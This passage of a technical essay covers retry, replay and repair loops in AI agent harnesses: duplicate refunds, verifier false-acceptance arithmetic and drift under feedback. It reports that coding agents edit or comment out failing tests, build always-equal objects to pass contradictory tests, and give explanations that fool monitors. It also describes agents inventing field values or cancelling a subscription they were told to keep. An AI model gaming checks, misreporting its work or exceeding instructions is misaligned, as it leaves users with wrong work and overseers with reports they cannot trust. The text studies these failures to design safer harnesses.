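| Fixed at the decision and stored outside the model | Same key, if the harness links the retry to the first decision | Two keys, so both refunds happen |

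The harness has to store the key somewhere the restore doesn't touch. If it keeps the key in the agent's notes, going back to the checkpoint erases it. The harness also has to store the original request, because a service may reject the old key if it arrives with the new memo.

The condition in the table's last row is the difficult part. If the harness calls the model again after a restart and the model outputs a refund request, the harness must determine whether this is the decision it already stored. The most direct solution is to avoid calling the model again.

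### Returning recorded results

Durable execution lets programs survive crashes by storing the result of each step as it finishes. After a crash, the software can rerun the program from the beginning, using the stored results instead of repeating finished steps. This technique is called record-and-replay. For an agent, the model's output is also a recorded step, so the harness reads the decision to refund customer A from the log, with its original wording and key, instead of calling the model again and possibly getting different wording.

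A crash can still fall between two entries in the log. The safest order is to store the request and its key, then send the request, then store the response. What the harness can do after a restart depends on how far it got:

| When the crash happens | What the log contains | What the harness can do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the harness stores the request | Nothing about the refund | Let the model decide again, since no request has gone out |
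| After it stores the request but before it stores the response | The request and its key | Resend the stored request with its key, or ask the service what happened |
| After it stores the response | The request, key and response | Return the stored response without contacting the service |

The middle row is the ambiguous outcome from the previous section, and a log can't remove the ambiguity. Resending is safe only if the service accepts keys and still has this one stored. Zhang's rule, "reopen is not redispatch", is stricter. After a crash, an unconfirmed action stays marked as unknown. The software may query the service for a receipt if the service supports this, but it may not assume that the action failed or simply resend the request.

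Replay also requires the harness to match each step to the right log entry. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a paper on debugging groups of agents, has the harness return a recorded result only if the request comes at the same position in the run and has the same content after normalization. It also requires the task, code and settings to stay fixed, the surrounding program to behave deterministically, and the log to include every model response, tool result and scheduling decision that affects the run. The model doesn't have to be deterministic, because its old outputs come from the log. In a small demonstration in *Chronicle* (2026), full replay of six recorded failures made no model calls and reproduced each run identically 20 times. Full replay removes the sources of variation, so this result is expected, but running the agents afresh could not have guaranteed it.

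The log also has to stop two processes from using the same entry at once. Khan had several processes resume a single paused LangGraph step, which could happen if a message arrived more than once. In 36 of 40 test combinations, every process ran the action behind the pause, and in the other four, at least 93% did. In Khan's repair, the first process claims the step in a shared database before anything runs, and the software blocks the others.

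Replay prevents repeated outside effects only in the part of the run that comes from the log. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets a stuck agent return to an earlier checkpoint. Everything up to the checkpoint comes from the log, so outside effects from that part don't happen again. After the checkpoint, the agent makes new decisions. AgentRewind restores the files in the agent's workspace, but it can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. If the agent refunded customer A after the checkpoint, that refund still stands, and the restored agent may send it again. The agent keeps a summary of the abandoned attempt, but the paper describes this as a place for disproved hypotheses and alternative strategies, so it may not include a completed payment.

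Researchers who replay runs to test agents have the same difficulty. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of error recovery, treats restoring a checkpoint and replaying a finished run as separate operations because a replay can diverge, for example at a command that depends on the network. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) notes that a list of prepared responses stops working once the agent asks a different question, so the designer needs an explicit rule for calls that match nothing in the record.

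### When the new request doesn't match the record

ACRFence proposes a rule called replay-or-fork. Software between the agent and its tools records every irreversible call. After a restore, a second model compares each new call with the recorded one and separates incidental fields, such as reference numbers and timestamps, from fields that carry intent, such as the amount and the recipient. If only incidental fields differ, the software returns the recorded response and doesn't execute the call. If the intent differs, the software blocks the call, shows the agent the earlier entry and requires it to declare a new branch of work, called a fork, before it can continue.

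If a restored agent requested customer A's refund under a new reference, the rule would return the record of the first refund. If the agent asked to refund customer B instead, the rule would block the request until the agent declared a fork. Developers wouldn't have to list the important fields for every tool, since the second model would work them out. But because the rule still compares content, if the employee wanted two identical refunds and the crash came after the first, the model could easily mistake the second refund for a repeat. The model would also have to judge whether two memos mean the same thing, which is difficult because they are free text.

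Zheng and colleagues did not build or evaluate this mechanism. Their ten trials demonstrate only the duplicate transfers, and they acknowledge that the second model could misclassify a call or be deceived. A wrong match would silently cancel a payment the user wanted. A missed match would block a harmless repeat or, if the agent then declared a fork, let it through as a second payment.

*ADF-EA* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a system for agents that control physical devices, relies less on comparing content. It identifies an operation by its task, its target, the capability used, the arguments and whether it is the first or a later intended occurrence. Each try is a numbered attempt at that operation. An agent that switches to another provider, calls the tool by a different name or revises its plan is still attempting the same operation, so its retry limit doesn't reset. If the user wants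 something done twice, the task specification has to list two occurrences.

The system also distinguishes retrying an action from repairing an effect that has been lost. In one example, an agent has to open a cabinet, put an object inside and close the door. If the system has confirmed that the door was open and the door later swings shut, the agent may open it again. If the agent tried to put the object inside but can't confirm the result, it has to look for evidence and may not simply repeat the action. If the door is still open, the system rejects any request to open it because the request is redundant.

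The same distinctions apply to the refund task. If customer A's subscription has changed since the agent last confirmed it, the agent can repair it by setting it back. The agent can't repair a refund by issuing another one, because a refund is meant to be a single payment, not a lasting state.

In simulated household tasks, agents using ADF-EA completed all three repairs that the tasks required and made no improper repetitions when evidence stayed unavailable. Three repairs is a very small sample. The system also depends on a trusted task specification that sets how many times each action should happen. The employee wrote only "refund customer A 40 dollars", so somebody has to specify that this means one refund. If a model does this and specifies two, the system will treat the second refund as intended.

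### Does replay freeze a bad first decision?

One objection to returning old decisions is that it also preserves old mistakes. People often go back to a checkpoint because they want the agent to decide differently.

A program built with LangGraph can pause for a person's decision, then continue with the answer. Khan found that if the person goes back to the same pause and gives a different answer, LangGraph stores the second answer but continues with the result of the first. For example, if an employee approved a refund, then went back and rejected it, the program would still continue as if the refund had been approved. This happened in all five LangGraph releases Khan tested, and in all 40 trials with each language model.

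A system shouldn't act on every new answer, because a second answer to the same pause might be a deliberate change of mind, which the system should follow, or a stray message, which it should ignore. Khan proves that no system can guarantee both behaviors unless something in the request distinguishes the two. The person or program that resumes the run therefore has to specify whether to start a new branch. ACRFence's explicit fork serves the same purpose. In both designs, software can still recognize many accidental repeats.

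A new branch still doesn't undo what has already happened. Suppose the agent misread the invoice and refunded 400 dollars instead of 40. Asking the model again may produce the right amount, but customer A still has the 400. If the harness ignored the first refund and sent the corrected request, she would have 440. The first refund should therefore stay in the log, and the agent should decide what to do next, such as asking for 360 dollars back. That request would be a new action, so it would need its own key.

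AgentRewind shows that letting an agent make new decisions can be worthwhile when the system can undo the old ones. With both models tested, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, agents that could rewind completed more tasks than agents that continued from the damaged state or restarted. These were engineering tasks, with most of the work in files that AgentRewind could restore. An agent that mostly sends payments and emails would benefit less, because rewinding doesn't undo those actions.

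### What it costs to keep a record

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) measured what these precautions achieve together and how much they slow a system down. The full version of Xu's software checks permissions, records each action before sending it, attaches a key, checks with the target service after a crash and stores protected evidence of the outcome. Xu compared it with three simpler versions in 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux, injecting crashes, lost responses and storage errors. All the target services were simulated.

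In 200 crash-and-replay trials on each platform, the full version produced no repeated effects, while each simpler version produced 117. A follow-up experiment suggests the simpler versions didn't duplicate everything because the service rejected some repeats. One of the three test operations moved a case from one status to another and worked only if the case still had the earlier status.

Xu kept the keys and the log but switched off the check with the service after a crash, and the study's title refers to the result. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 cases where the crash came after the effect, the software couldn't determine whether the action had happened. Customer A would have one refund, but the agent would have no basis for deciding whether to email her about it. With the check on, the software resolved all 100 cases.

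The protection slowed the system considerably in these tests. The full version handled about one-seventh as many operations per second as the simplest one (42 versus 319 on Linux, and 3 versus 21 on Windows). On Windows, the median delay grew by about 91 milliseconds, and the 95th percentile grew by about 1.3 seconds. Each action also used about 10 kilobytes more storage. Xu didn't measure the parts separately, and the Windows computer wrote to an external USB drive, so we can't tell from these figures how much overhead a key and a simple log would add on their own. The delay would hardly matter for an agent that makes a few refunds an hour, but it would for a service that handles thousands of actions a minute.

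Xu's trials also leave out the rewording that makes restarts dangerous for agents. Xu collected 96 model responses in advance and reused them in every trial, so the model never regenerated a request after a crash. The software computed each key from an action identifier and the full content of the request, so a reworded memo would have changed the key. The zero therefore shows that the system handles exact repeats well, but not how it would handle ACRFence's restored agents.

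Finally, a system that requires a complete record can get stuck when it can't write one. When Xu made evidence storage fail, the full version left 75 out of 100 actions unresolved because it would not mark an action as finished without proof. For a refund, stopping is probably better than guessing, but a person then has to check with the payment service and close each case by hand.

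## Does retrying until a check passes preserve the goal?

A stored key or a log protects a request that was right the first time. But when a check rejects the agent's output, the harness has to get a new version from the model, and many harnesses repeat this until a version passes. For coding agents the check is usually a test suite, while other agents use a schema or a second model. Checks sometimes accept wrong work, and every retry gives wrong work another chance to pass.

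### How a check's errors carry through

Suppose the model starts each attempt from scratch, so the attempts are independent. The outcome then depends only on three numbers: the share p of attempts that meet the goal, the chance s that the check accepts an attempt that meets it, and the chance f that the check accepts one that doesn't.

A single attempt is right and accepted with probability ps, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. The harness stops at the first acceptance, so the share of accepted outputs that are right is

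ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula, so an output accepted on the fifth attempt is as likely to be right as one accepted on the first. But the completion rate rises with the number of attempts. If a = ps + (1 − p)f is the chance that the check accepts any one attempt, then allowing up to n attempts completes 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ of the tasks, which approaches 100% as n grows.

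For example, take a model that gets 30% of attempts right and a check that accepts all right attempts and 20% of wrong ones (p = 0.3, s = 1, f = 0.2):

| Attempts allowed | Tasks completed | Delivered right | Delivered wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 30% | 14% |
| 2 | 69% | 47% | 22% |
| 5 | 94.5% | 64% | 30% |
| No limit | 100% | 68% | 32% |

Retrying helps here, but allowing five attempts instead of one more than doubles wrong deliveries as well as right ones, and the pipeline records the wrong ones as successes. Someone who sees only the completion rate would think the agent does 94.5% of its tasks correctly, when it does 64%.

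Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the same formula for a system that generates a fixed number of candidates and picks at random among the accepted ones. Iyengar also shows that false acceptances reduce the rate of correct deliveries by at most n × f. With f = 0.005 and five attempts, the reduction is at most 2.5 percentage points. A check can therefore look almost perfect in a trial with few attempts and still limit the results once the harness allows hundreds.

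Unless f is zero, a check that rejects good work lowers the share of accepted outputs that are right, even though the harness can try again. If the check in the example rejected half of the right attempts (s = 0.5), that share would fall from 68% to 52%, because wrong attempts would get more chances to pass before a right one did.

### Why later acceptances are less reliable

Real batches mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with an 80% chance that any attempt is right, and half are hard, with a 5% chance. Suppose also that the check accepts every right attempt and 10% of wrong ones. After one attempt per task, 88% of the accepted outputs are right. If the harness retries every task until the check accepts an attempt, that share falls to 66%.

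The drop occurs because most of the tasks left to retry are hard. The check accepts the first attempt on 82% of the easy tasks but only 14.5% of the hard ones, so 83% of the tasks that go to a second attempt are hard. On a hard task, an accepted output is more likely to be wrong than right.

| Attempt on which the check accepts | Share of the batch | Accepted outputs that are right |
|---|---|---|
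| First | 48% | 88% |
| Second | 14% | 69% |
| Third | 7% | 47% |
| Fourth | 5% | 38% |

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found that the more attempts they allowed a model at a programming task, the larger the share of accepted programs that were wrong. They accepted programs that passed the original tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and used a much larger set of tests to decide which of those programs were right. They attribute the increase to most tasks being either very easy or very hard for a given model. The increase was steep for Llama-3.1-70B but gradual for some other models.

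These models are old, but the argument holds for any model, as long as the check sometimes accepts wrong work and the tasks vary in difficulty. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved competition math problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, it would have solved 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. It actually solved 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

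A more capable model doesn't necessarily lower f. On three coding benchmarks, Iyengar found that wrong answers from stronger models passed the tests more often than those from weaker models. In the study by Stroebl and colleagues, stronger models' accepted programs were still more reliable, because fewer of their attempts were wrong. Some weaker models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

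### When another attempt is worth making

Whether to retry depends on what a wrong result costs. Let a right result be worth B, let a wrong one that passes the check cost C, and count a task with no accepted output as zero. Leaving aside the price of computation, another attempt is worth making if

psB > (1 − p)fC

In the first example, this holds as long as a wrong result does less than about 2.1 times as much harm as a right one does good. In the mixed batch, the limit is 40 times for an easy task but only about 0.5 times for a hard one. If the harness could distinguish easy tasks from hard ones, it should retry the easy ones almost regardless of how harmful errors are and often leave the hard ones to a person.

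The harness usually can't identify hard tasks in advance, but each rejection is evidence that a task is hard. If a wrong result does as much harm as a right one does good, the harness should stop retrying once a result accepted on the next attempt would more likely be wrong than right. In the mixed batch, that means stopping after two attempts, or after one if a wrong result does four times as much harm.

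Stroebl and colleagues did a similar calculation with real programs, drawing up to 200 attempts per task. When the harm from a wrong program was four times the benefit of a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for each of the four models they compared. When the harm was high enough, the best number of attempts was zero. Giving up early may also save tokens. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) reports that inputs with lower pass rates produce longer outputs, so attempts on solvable inputs use fewer tokens.

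All of this assumes that rejected attempts have no effect, which is reasonable for code in an isolated workspace. But if the agent issues customer A's refund before the check runs, she has been paid even if the check rejects the attempt, so the check has to run first.

### When the model can aim at the check

Attempts are rarely independent in practice, because the harness usually shows the model the error message or the failing test. The model can then write something that satisfies the check, which may be easier than meeting the goal. The chance of a false acceptance is no longer a fixed property of the check, since it depends on what the model knows about it. (The next section covers how much each round of repair gains.)

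In a mild version of this, the code fits the test too narrowly. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) describes a patch by Claude for a charting library that couldn't copy an empty data series properly. The patch avoided the call that had failed and passed all the developers' tests, but it didn't implement copying as the developers intended. Patches that passed the tests but were wrong made up 16.38% of the faulty repairs in that study.

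*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) compared first patches with retried ones on 449 reported software problems. One tool wrote a patch, another wrote a test from the problem report, and the project's own hidden tests decided whether the patch was right. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 first patches passed the generated test, and 50 of them (21.8%) were wrong. In all, 229 first patches were right (the matching number is a coincidence), so s is about 0.78 and f is about 0.23. The error rate in the first example above is therefore not unusually high.

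The researchers then ran a repair loop of up to 15 rounds on the 220 patches that had failed. Another 22 passed, but 14 of these were wrong. With GPT-4o, 13 of 22 were wrong. The higher error rate doesn't prove that the model was fitting its patches to the test, because harder problems are more likely to reach the loop, as in the mixed batch. Some of the generated tests had also rejected patches that were already correct.

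The loop increased the number of passing patches more than the number of correct ones. Eight of Claude's newly accepted patches were correct, but one of them had been correct before the loop started. The loop also turned two other correct patches into wrong ones. Overall, it solved five more problems, but 14 more wrong patches passed their tests.

An agent can also change the test. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this "validation retreat". The study examined 150 software problems that at least one of three tools, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had failed to solve. In one case, an agent's patch for the web framework Django failed the agent's own test script. The agent then rewrote the script, arguing that the new version would "better match real Django usage", and left the faulty patch in place. In other cases, agents commented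 out a failing assertion or loosened its condition. Because the sample contains only failures, it shows that agents do this but not how often they do it in ordinary work.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often agents violate the specification to pass tests. They changed the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, a test might require a function to return two different values for the same input. They told the agents to follow the instructions and to stop and report a faulty test, so any pass counts as cheating.

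GPT-5 cheated in 54% of software tasks with contradictory tests, and Claude Opus 4.1 in 50%. Claude models mostly edited the tests, despite an explicit instruction not to. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. In one case, GPT-5 created an object that counted as equal to any text it was compared with, so two contradictory assertions both passed.

ImpossibleBench also gives the most direct evidence on retries, because Zhong and colleagues compared single submissions with repeated ones. Letting agents resubmit after a failed test raised the average cheating rate on the contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%, and the pass rate on the original, solvable tasks from 80% to 83%. Some of those extra passes may also be cheating, since the agents could edit the tests on the solvable tasks too. On this evidence, retrying increases cheating but doesn't cause most of it.

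These rates can't be carried over to everyday tasks, where an honest solution usually exists, or to current models, which have been studied with different kinds of tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all the frontier models Britain's AI Security Institute tested tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations. The institute attributes this partly to how each model was trained, not only to its capability. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs as successes raised the testing organization METR's estimate of the length of tasks the model can complete about tenfold, to over 270 hours. Neither result isolates retries, but the second shows how much measured success can depend on whether such passes count.

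### When the test itself is wrong

Even without cheating, a model can go wrong by satisfying a faulty test. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation*, trained a small model to write tests that expose bugs in a program and to repair the program. Their system, FixAudit, treats generated tests as hints. During training, the reward for a repair depends on hidden tests, so the model can learn to ignore a bad hint.

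In one comparison, the researchers instead required the model to pass the generated test in the final stage of training. The average share of problems solved across four benchmarks fell from 34.66% to 31.07%, with a drop on each benchmark. Both versions did far better than the same model without the framework, which solved 13.41%. So the tests were useful, but requiring the model to pass them removed some of the benefit.

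Faulty tests are a likely explanation. Among the generated tests that the researchers could check against a known solution, 24% on one benchmark and 29% on another had the wrong expected output. A correct program fails such a test, so the only way to pass is to make the program wrong.

### Required fields and invented values

A schema check can put an agent in the same position. Suppose a refund tool requires an invoice number in the form "INV-" followed by four digits. The employee wrote only "the March invoice", and the agent hasn't looked up the number, so it leaves the field empty. The check rejects the request and returns an error that the field is required. On the second attempt, the agent enters "INV-0317", which has the right form, and the request passes.

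The schema checks only the value's format, so it accepts any invented number in the right format and rejects a field honestly left blank. In the notation above, f is 1 for these correctly formatted inventions. The payment service may catch the error if the number matches no invoice, but the refund can go through if it matches another invoice, whether customer A's or another customer's.

Some services prevent format errors by letting the model generate only text that fits the schema. This avoids the retry, but the model may still make up a value because it has to put something in the field.

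A better schema lets the model enter a value such as "unknown" when it doesn't have the invoice number, and the harness then looks up the invoice or asks the employee. The harness should also check that the invoice exists, belongs to customer A and dates from March. The error message should be "Look up the invoice number or report that you can't find it" rather than "field required", which doesn't tell the model how to get the right value.

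Coding experiments provide some support for giving agents an honest way to report that they can't complete a task. When Zhong and colleagues let agents flag a task for a person and stop, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. The wording of the instructions also had a large effect. On a simpler set of contradictory tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt, but 1% of the time when the prompt told it to stop and explain any faulty test. An "unknown" option in a form is a more limited way to let agents report a problem, although these experiments didn't test forms.

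### Do stronger or hidden checks solve the problem?

A better check makes extra attempts safer. In the first example, reducing f from 0.2 to 0.02 raises the share of accepted outputs that are right from 68% to 96%. For the hard tasks in the mixed batch, the same reduction raises the share from 34% to 72%. But some obvious ways of strengthening a check hardly reduce f.

One way to strengthen the check is to add more tests from the same source. *Verification Trap* (2026) examined coding tasks whose description contained a false premise. A model wrote tests, and the system used them to choose among 64 candidate programs. On one benchmark, the system chose a wrong program when a right one was available about as often with 30 tests as with 5. On another, the larger set reduced the rate of this error by at most about three points. The paper attributes this to contaminated evidence. If all thirty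 tests share a misunderstanding, a program with the same misunderstanding will pass them all.

Adding judges can fail for a similar reason. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one math benchmark passed at least six of eight language-model judges. Suppose each judge has a 90% chance of accepting a right answer, an 80% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the most convincing fifth, and no chance of accepting any other wrong answer. A majority vote of nine such judges accepts nearly all the right answers and nearly all the convincing wrong ones. If 30% of attempts are right, the share of accepted answers that are right falls slightly, from 71% with one judge to 69% with nine. Iyengar proves that, when attempts are unlimited, extra votes lower this share if they raise false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Real judges met this condition on that math benchmark but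 not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

Models are especially lenient when they check their own work, at least on questions about medical images. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models answered such questions and then checked their answers. The odds of a mistaken check were about 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. At that ratio, a model that wrongly rejects 2% of its right answers would accept about 53% of its wrong ones.

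A check can also be made too strict. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested programs that models wrote to check the work of agents. In one batch of 222, between 68 and 75, depending on the conditions, rejected every output for their task, including the correct ones. Retrying against such a check can never succeed. A harness can catch this fault early by first running each new check on a known correct output, if it has one.

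Hiding the check has worked better. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored the lost performance and stopped tampering, but it didn't stop agents from writing code that recognized a particular test and returned the expected answer.

A hidden check also reveals some information each time it rejects an attempt. Ahmed and colleagues hid the generated tests and told the model only whether its code had passed. With Claude, 18 more patches passed, but 13 of them were wrong. When they also removed the other debugging information from the prompt, 8 out of 14 were wrong. When the model could see the test, 14 out of 22 were wrong. These samples are too small to rank the three arrangements, but none of the arrangements made retried patches reliable. A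 safer design runs a separate set of tests once, on the final output, and doesn't retry if they fail, because retrying would make those tests part of the loop.

A second model can check for tampering, but the monitors in ImpossibleBench caught only 42% to 65% of the cheating on the larger software tasks. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 had to make Django prefer a new setting name over an outdated one, but the altered test required the opposite. The agent followed the test and described its choice as backward compatibility, and the monitor accepted the explanation. Probes that directly test what an output means, covered in a later section, are meant to avoid this reliance on the agent's account.

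Even a correct test covers only what its author thought to include. Ahmed and colleagues gave the models the projects' own acceptance tests, which are normally hidden. Among the patches that passed, 5.8% of Claude's and 11.3% of GPT-4o's broke something else that had worked before. Similarly, a check for customer A might cover the 40-dollar refund and the email but not her subscription. An attempt that also canceled the subscription would then pass, and the harness would not retry.

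## Does showing an agent its failed attempts keep it on the task?

When a check rejects an attempt, the harness can resend only the original request or also show the model what went wrong. Showing the failure gives the model information it needs to correct the fault, but it also fills the context with the model's own mistakes, so the user's request becomes a smaller part of what the model reads.

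### What the model reads before it tries again

*Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual repair loop, in which the harness sends the model an error report after each failed check until a version passes or the loop reaches its limit. The new prompt normally contains the request, the last output and the error report. Dixit's image-editing agent, for example, gets back its previous plan and the second model's reason for rejecting the result. Some harnesses rebuild the prompt for each repair, while others add every attempt and error to one long conversation.

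Suppose the refund tool rejects customer A's refund first for a missing invoice number, then for a wrongly formatted amount, and then for a missing reason code. If the harness keeps everything, the model reads the employee's sentence once, followed by three failed requests and three error messages. The errors help the model fill in the form, but they don't mention the email or the subscription, so the recent context contains no reminder of either.

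The error report therefore makes the fault easier to fix, but the record of failures can make the model's next attempt more like its earlier outputs and less faithful to the request.

### What each repair adds

Kiecker and colleagues ran four existing coding tools and a plain chat loop with three low-cost models (Gemma-4, Qwen3.5 and gpt-4o-mini), allowing up to ten repairs. They ran two versions of one tool, OpenCodeInterpreter. The table shows how much each repair raised the share of completed tasks relative to the previous step, averaged across the models.

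| Tool and task | Repair 1 | Repair 2 | Repair 3 | Repair 4 | Repair 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat loop, writing tests | 266.7% | 92.2% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 5.9% |
| CASCADE, writing tests | 14.3% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| INTERVENOR, writing code | 6.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| LDB, translating code | 31.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests in the first prompt | 4.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
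| OpenCodeInterpreter, no tests in the first prompt | 871.4% | 11.0% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Most of the gain came in the first three or four repairs. In the last two rows, the same tool writes the same programs, and the main difference is whether the first prompt included the tests. Without the tests, the first error report gave the model requirements it hadn't seen, and the number of completed tasks rose almost tenfold. With them, the first repair added less than 5%. This suggests that some of the gain came from seeing requirements that a harness could have put in the first prompt, rather than from skill at repair.

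The curve flattens partly because the tasks left for late repairs are hard, as in the previous section's mixed batch, so it doesn't show that failed attempts harm the model. Kiecker and colleagues also counted passed checks, not whether the user's goal was met, and didn't repeat every set-up to measure random variation.

Dixit's results follow a similar curve. His agent solved about 62% of tasks on the first attempt, 70% within two attempts, 75% within three, and about 79% within five. The second attempt solved about 21% of the tasks still unsolved, the third about 17%, and the last two together about 16%. Dixit noticed that after a rejection the planner often reworded its previous plan without changing its structure, and that beyond the third attempt it mostly reused earlier sequences of tools.

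He also reports that the agent repaired 25% to 33% of first failures in every category of task. This doesn't fit the cumulative figures, because a rise from 62% to 79% means that the agent repaired 17 of every 38 failures, or about 45%. He doesn't explain the difference.

Dixit classed 28% of the failures as semantic drift, the largest group. Typically, the agent edited one object when the instruction concerned the whole scene, or substituted an operation that looked right but didn't do what the user wanted. Missed objects made up 22% of failures, partial fixes 20%, ambiguous instructions 18% and faulty tool settings 12%. This is one author's study of one agent configuration, and it didn't include fresh attempts at the same tasks for comparison, so it can't show that seeing the failures caused the drift.

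These studies support a low default limit on repairs, but not a universal limit of three. OpenCodeInterpreter gained almost nothing after one repair, while the plain chat loop was still improving at the fifth. Most of the models were also small or old. A stronger model may need fewer repairs or make better use of later ones.

### How fixing one fault can undo something else

Agyekum and Santos (2026), in *Does Fixing Break Security?*, tracked what happens to the parts of an output that were already right, which a count of completed tasks doesn't measure. They had two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, write Terraform, a language for describing cloud resources such as storage and access rules. A scanner called Checkov tested each version against numbered security checks, and the harness returned the errors to the model for up to five repairs. The study covers 5,968 runs on 458 tasks.

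Earlier studies of such loops reported the best result so far, which can never fall. Agyekum and Santos compared each version with the one before. Among 4,440 repair steps with scanner results before and after, between 5.2% and 24.8% broke a check that had passed. The higher figure includes cases where a check passed for one storage bucket and then failed for another, even if neither bucket had changed. The lower figure counts only checks that went from passing for every resource to failing for every resource, so it misses partial damage. As a share of all runs, the figures are 3.3% and 13.8%, but many runs had no pair of versions to compare.

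Large rewrites did more damage than small ones. Steps that broke a check changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for the other steps. In 79% of the steps that broke something (on the higher count), the model had added, removed or replaced whole resources. A program assigned these causes by comparing the versions, and nobody checked its labels by hand.

A model that rewrites a whole file to fix one fault also rewrites everything that was correct. Suppose the file has 20 correct settings that the error report doesn't mention, and each has an independent 1% chance of being dropped. The chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The loop will detect the loss only if a check covers that setting.

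Sometimes the repair breaks the other requirement. Suppose the refund tool returns the error "refunds are unavailable while a subscription is active". The agent cancels customer A's subscription and tries again, and the refund goes through. This fixes the only fault the tool reported, but the employee had asked the agent to leave the subscription alone, and no error message repeated that instruction.

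When a check does cover the damage, the loop often repairs it. In the Terraform study, 36.6% of broken checks passed again later, most of them at the next repair. But 28.5% of runs contained checks that flipped back and forth between passing and failing. The three checks that did so most often all concerned access policies, and Agyekum and Santos suggest that the models cycled between versions that each satisfied different rules. The 28.5% is hard to reconcile with another figure in the study. A check that flips back and forth must fail at some point after passing, but at most 13.8% of runs are counted as having such a failure. The paper doesn't explain this. One possible reason is that the second count leaves out pairs of versions separated by one the scanner couldn't read.

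The average share of checks passed rose from 73.2% before any repair to 83.4% after the fourth, then fell to 82.6% after the fifth. Agyekum and Santos recommend stopping after the third repair, when the average was 83.1%. However, runs left the average once they had passed every check. It covers 3,151 runs after the first repair and only 1,029 after the fifth, so the final drop may reflect which runs remained.

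The case for keeping every version, so that the harness can return to a good one, is stronger. *Termination Lag* (2026), a study of when coding agents stop, cites work by Kim and others showing that later edits can destroy a correct fix made midway through a run. Agyekum and Santos also propose locking the settings that already pass and telling the model when a repair breaks one, but they tested neither idea. A simpler precaution is to rerun all the tests after each repair, not only the one that failed. In *Detect-Repair-Verify for Securing LLM-Generated Code*, Cheng (2026) runs the full set of functional tests after every security fix and lists semantic drift among the side effects to look for.

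### Do earlier errors cause later ones?

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used a simple task to separate the effect of past errors from that of a long context. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and chose what share of these would be wrong.

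With an error-free history, accuracy was lower at the hundredth turn than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the researchers planted more errors. Larger models were affected at least as much as smaller ones, but models that reason before they answer were largely unaffected. Many agents now use reasoning models, so the effect may matter less for them. A repair loop also differs from this test because it marks the earlier outputs as wrong, whereas the planted errors looked like ordinary answers.

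*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) argues that the harm is large. In its model, a task has T steps and each step fails with probability ε₀, so the first attempt succeeds with probability (1 − ε₀)ᵀ. If a failed attempt stays in the context, the error rate per step rises to ε₁. Fitting the model to results on a standard set of software repair tasks gives an ε₁ about 7.1 times ε₀. For a task with ten steps and an initial error rate of 2% per step, the success rate would then fall from 82% on the first attempt to 22% on the next.

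Yang's evidence is that 81.2% of tasks were solved within three attempts, compared with the 98.6% predicted if attempts were independent. But tasks of unequal difficulty produce the same kind of gap even when no failed attempt influences the next, as Iyengar's math problems did in the previous section. The 7.1 figure therefore can't be taken as a measure of harm from the context. Yang's theorem that clearing the context is always better also assumes that a failed attempt only raises the error rate, ignoring any help from the error report.

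*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested this more directly by measuring how likely six very small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) were to write a particular failing tool call before and after the harness recorded its failure. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When the models always chose the top-scoring token, they repeated the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure.

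To find the cause, Gumaan also recorded the call with a neutral reply that didn't reveal whether it had worked. If p is the probability of writing the failed call, the total change splits into two parts:

log p(after failure) − log p(before) = [log p(after neutral reply) − log p(before)] + [log p(after failure) − log p(after neutral reply)]

The first bracket is the effect of having the call in the context, and the second is the effect of marking it as failed. The first accounted for 83% of the change. In a test on faulty programs, the error message pushed the models away from the failed code, but the copying effect was far stronger.

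Adding an instruction not to repeat failed calls didn't help. Replacing the failed call with a short description, such as a note that one argument had the wrong format, removed 76% of the effect. Deleting the failure led to the most repetition, because a model that always chooses the top-scoring token makes the same mistake again when given the same context. Random sampling would make an identical repeat less likely. The effect was weaker in the larger models of each family, and Gumaan warns against extending the result to much larger ones.

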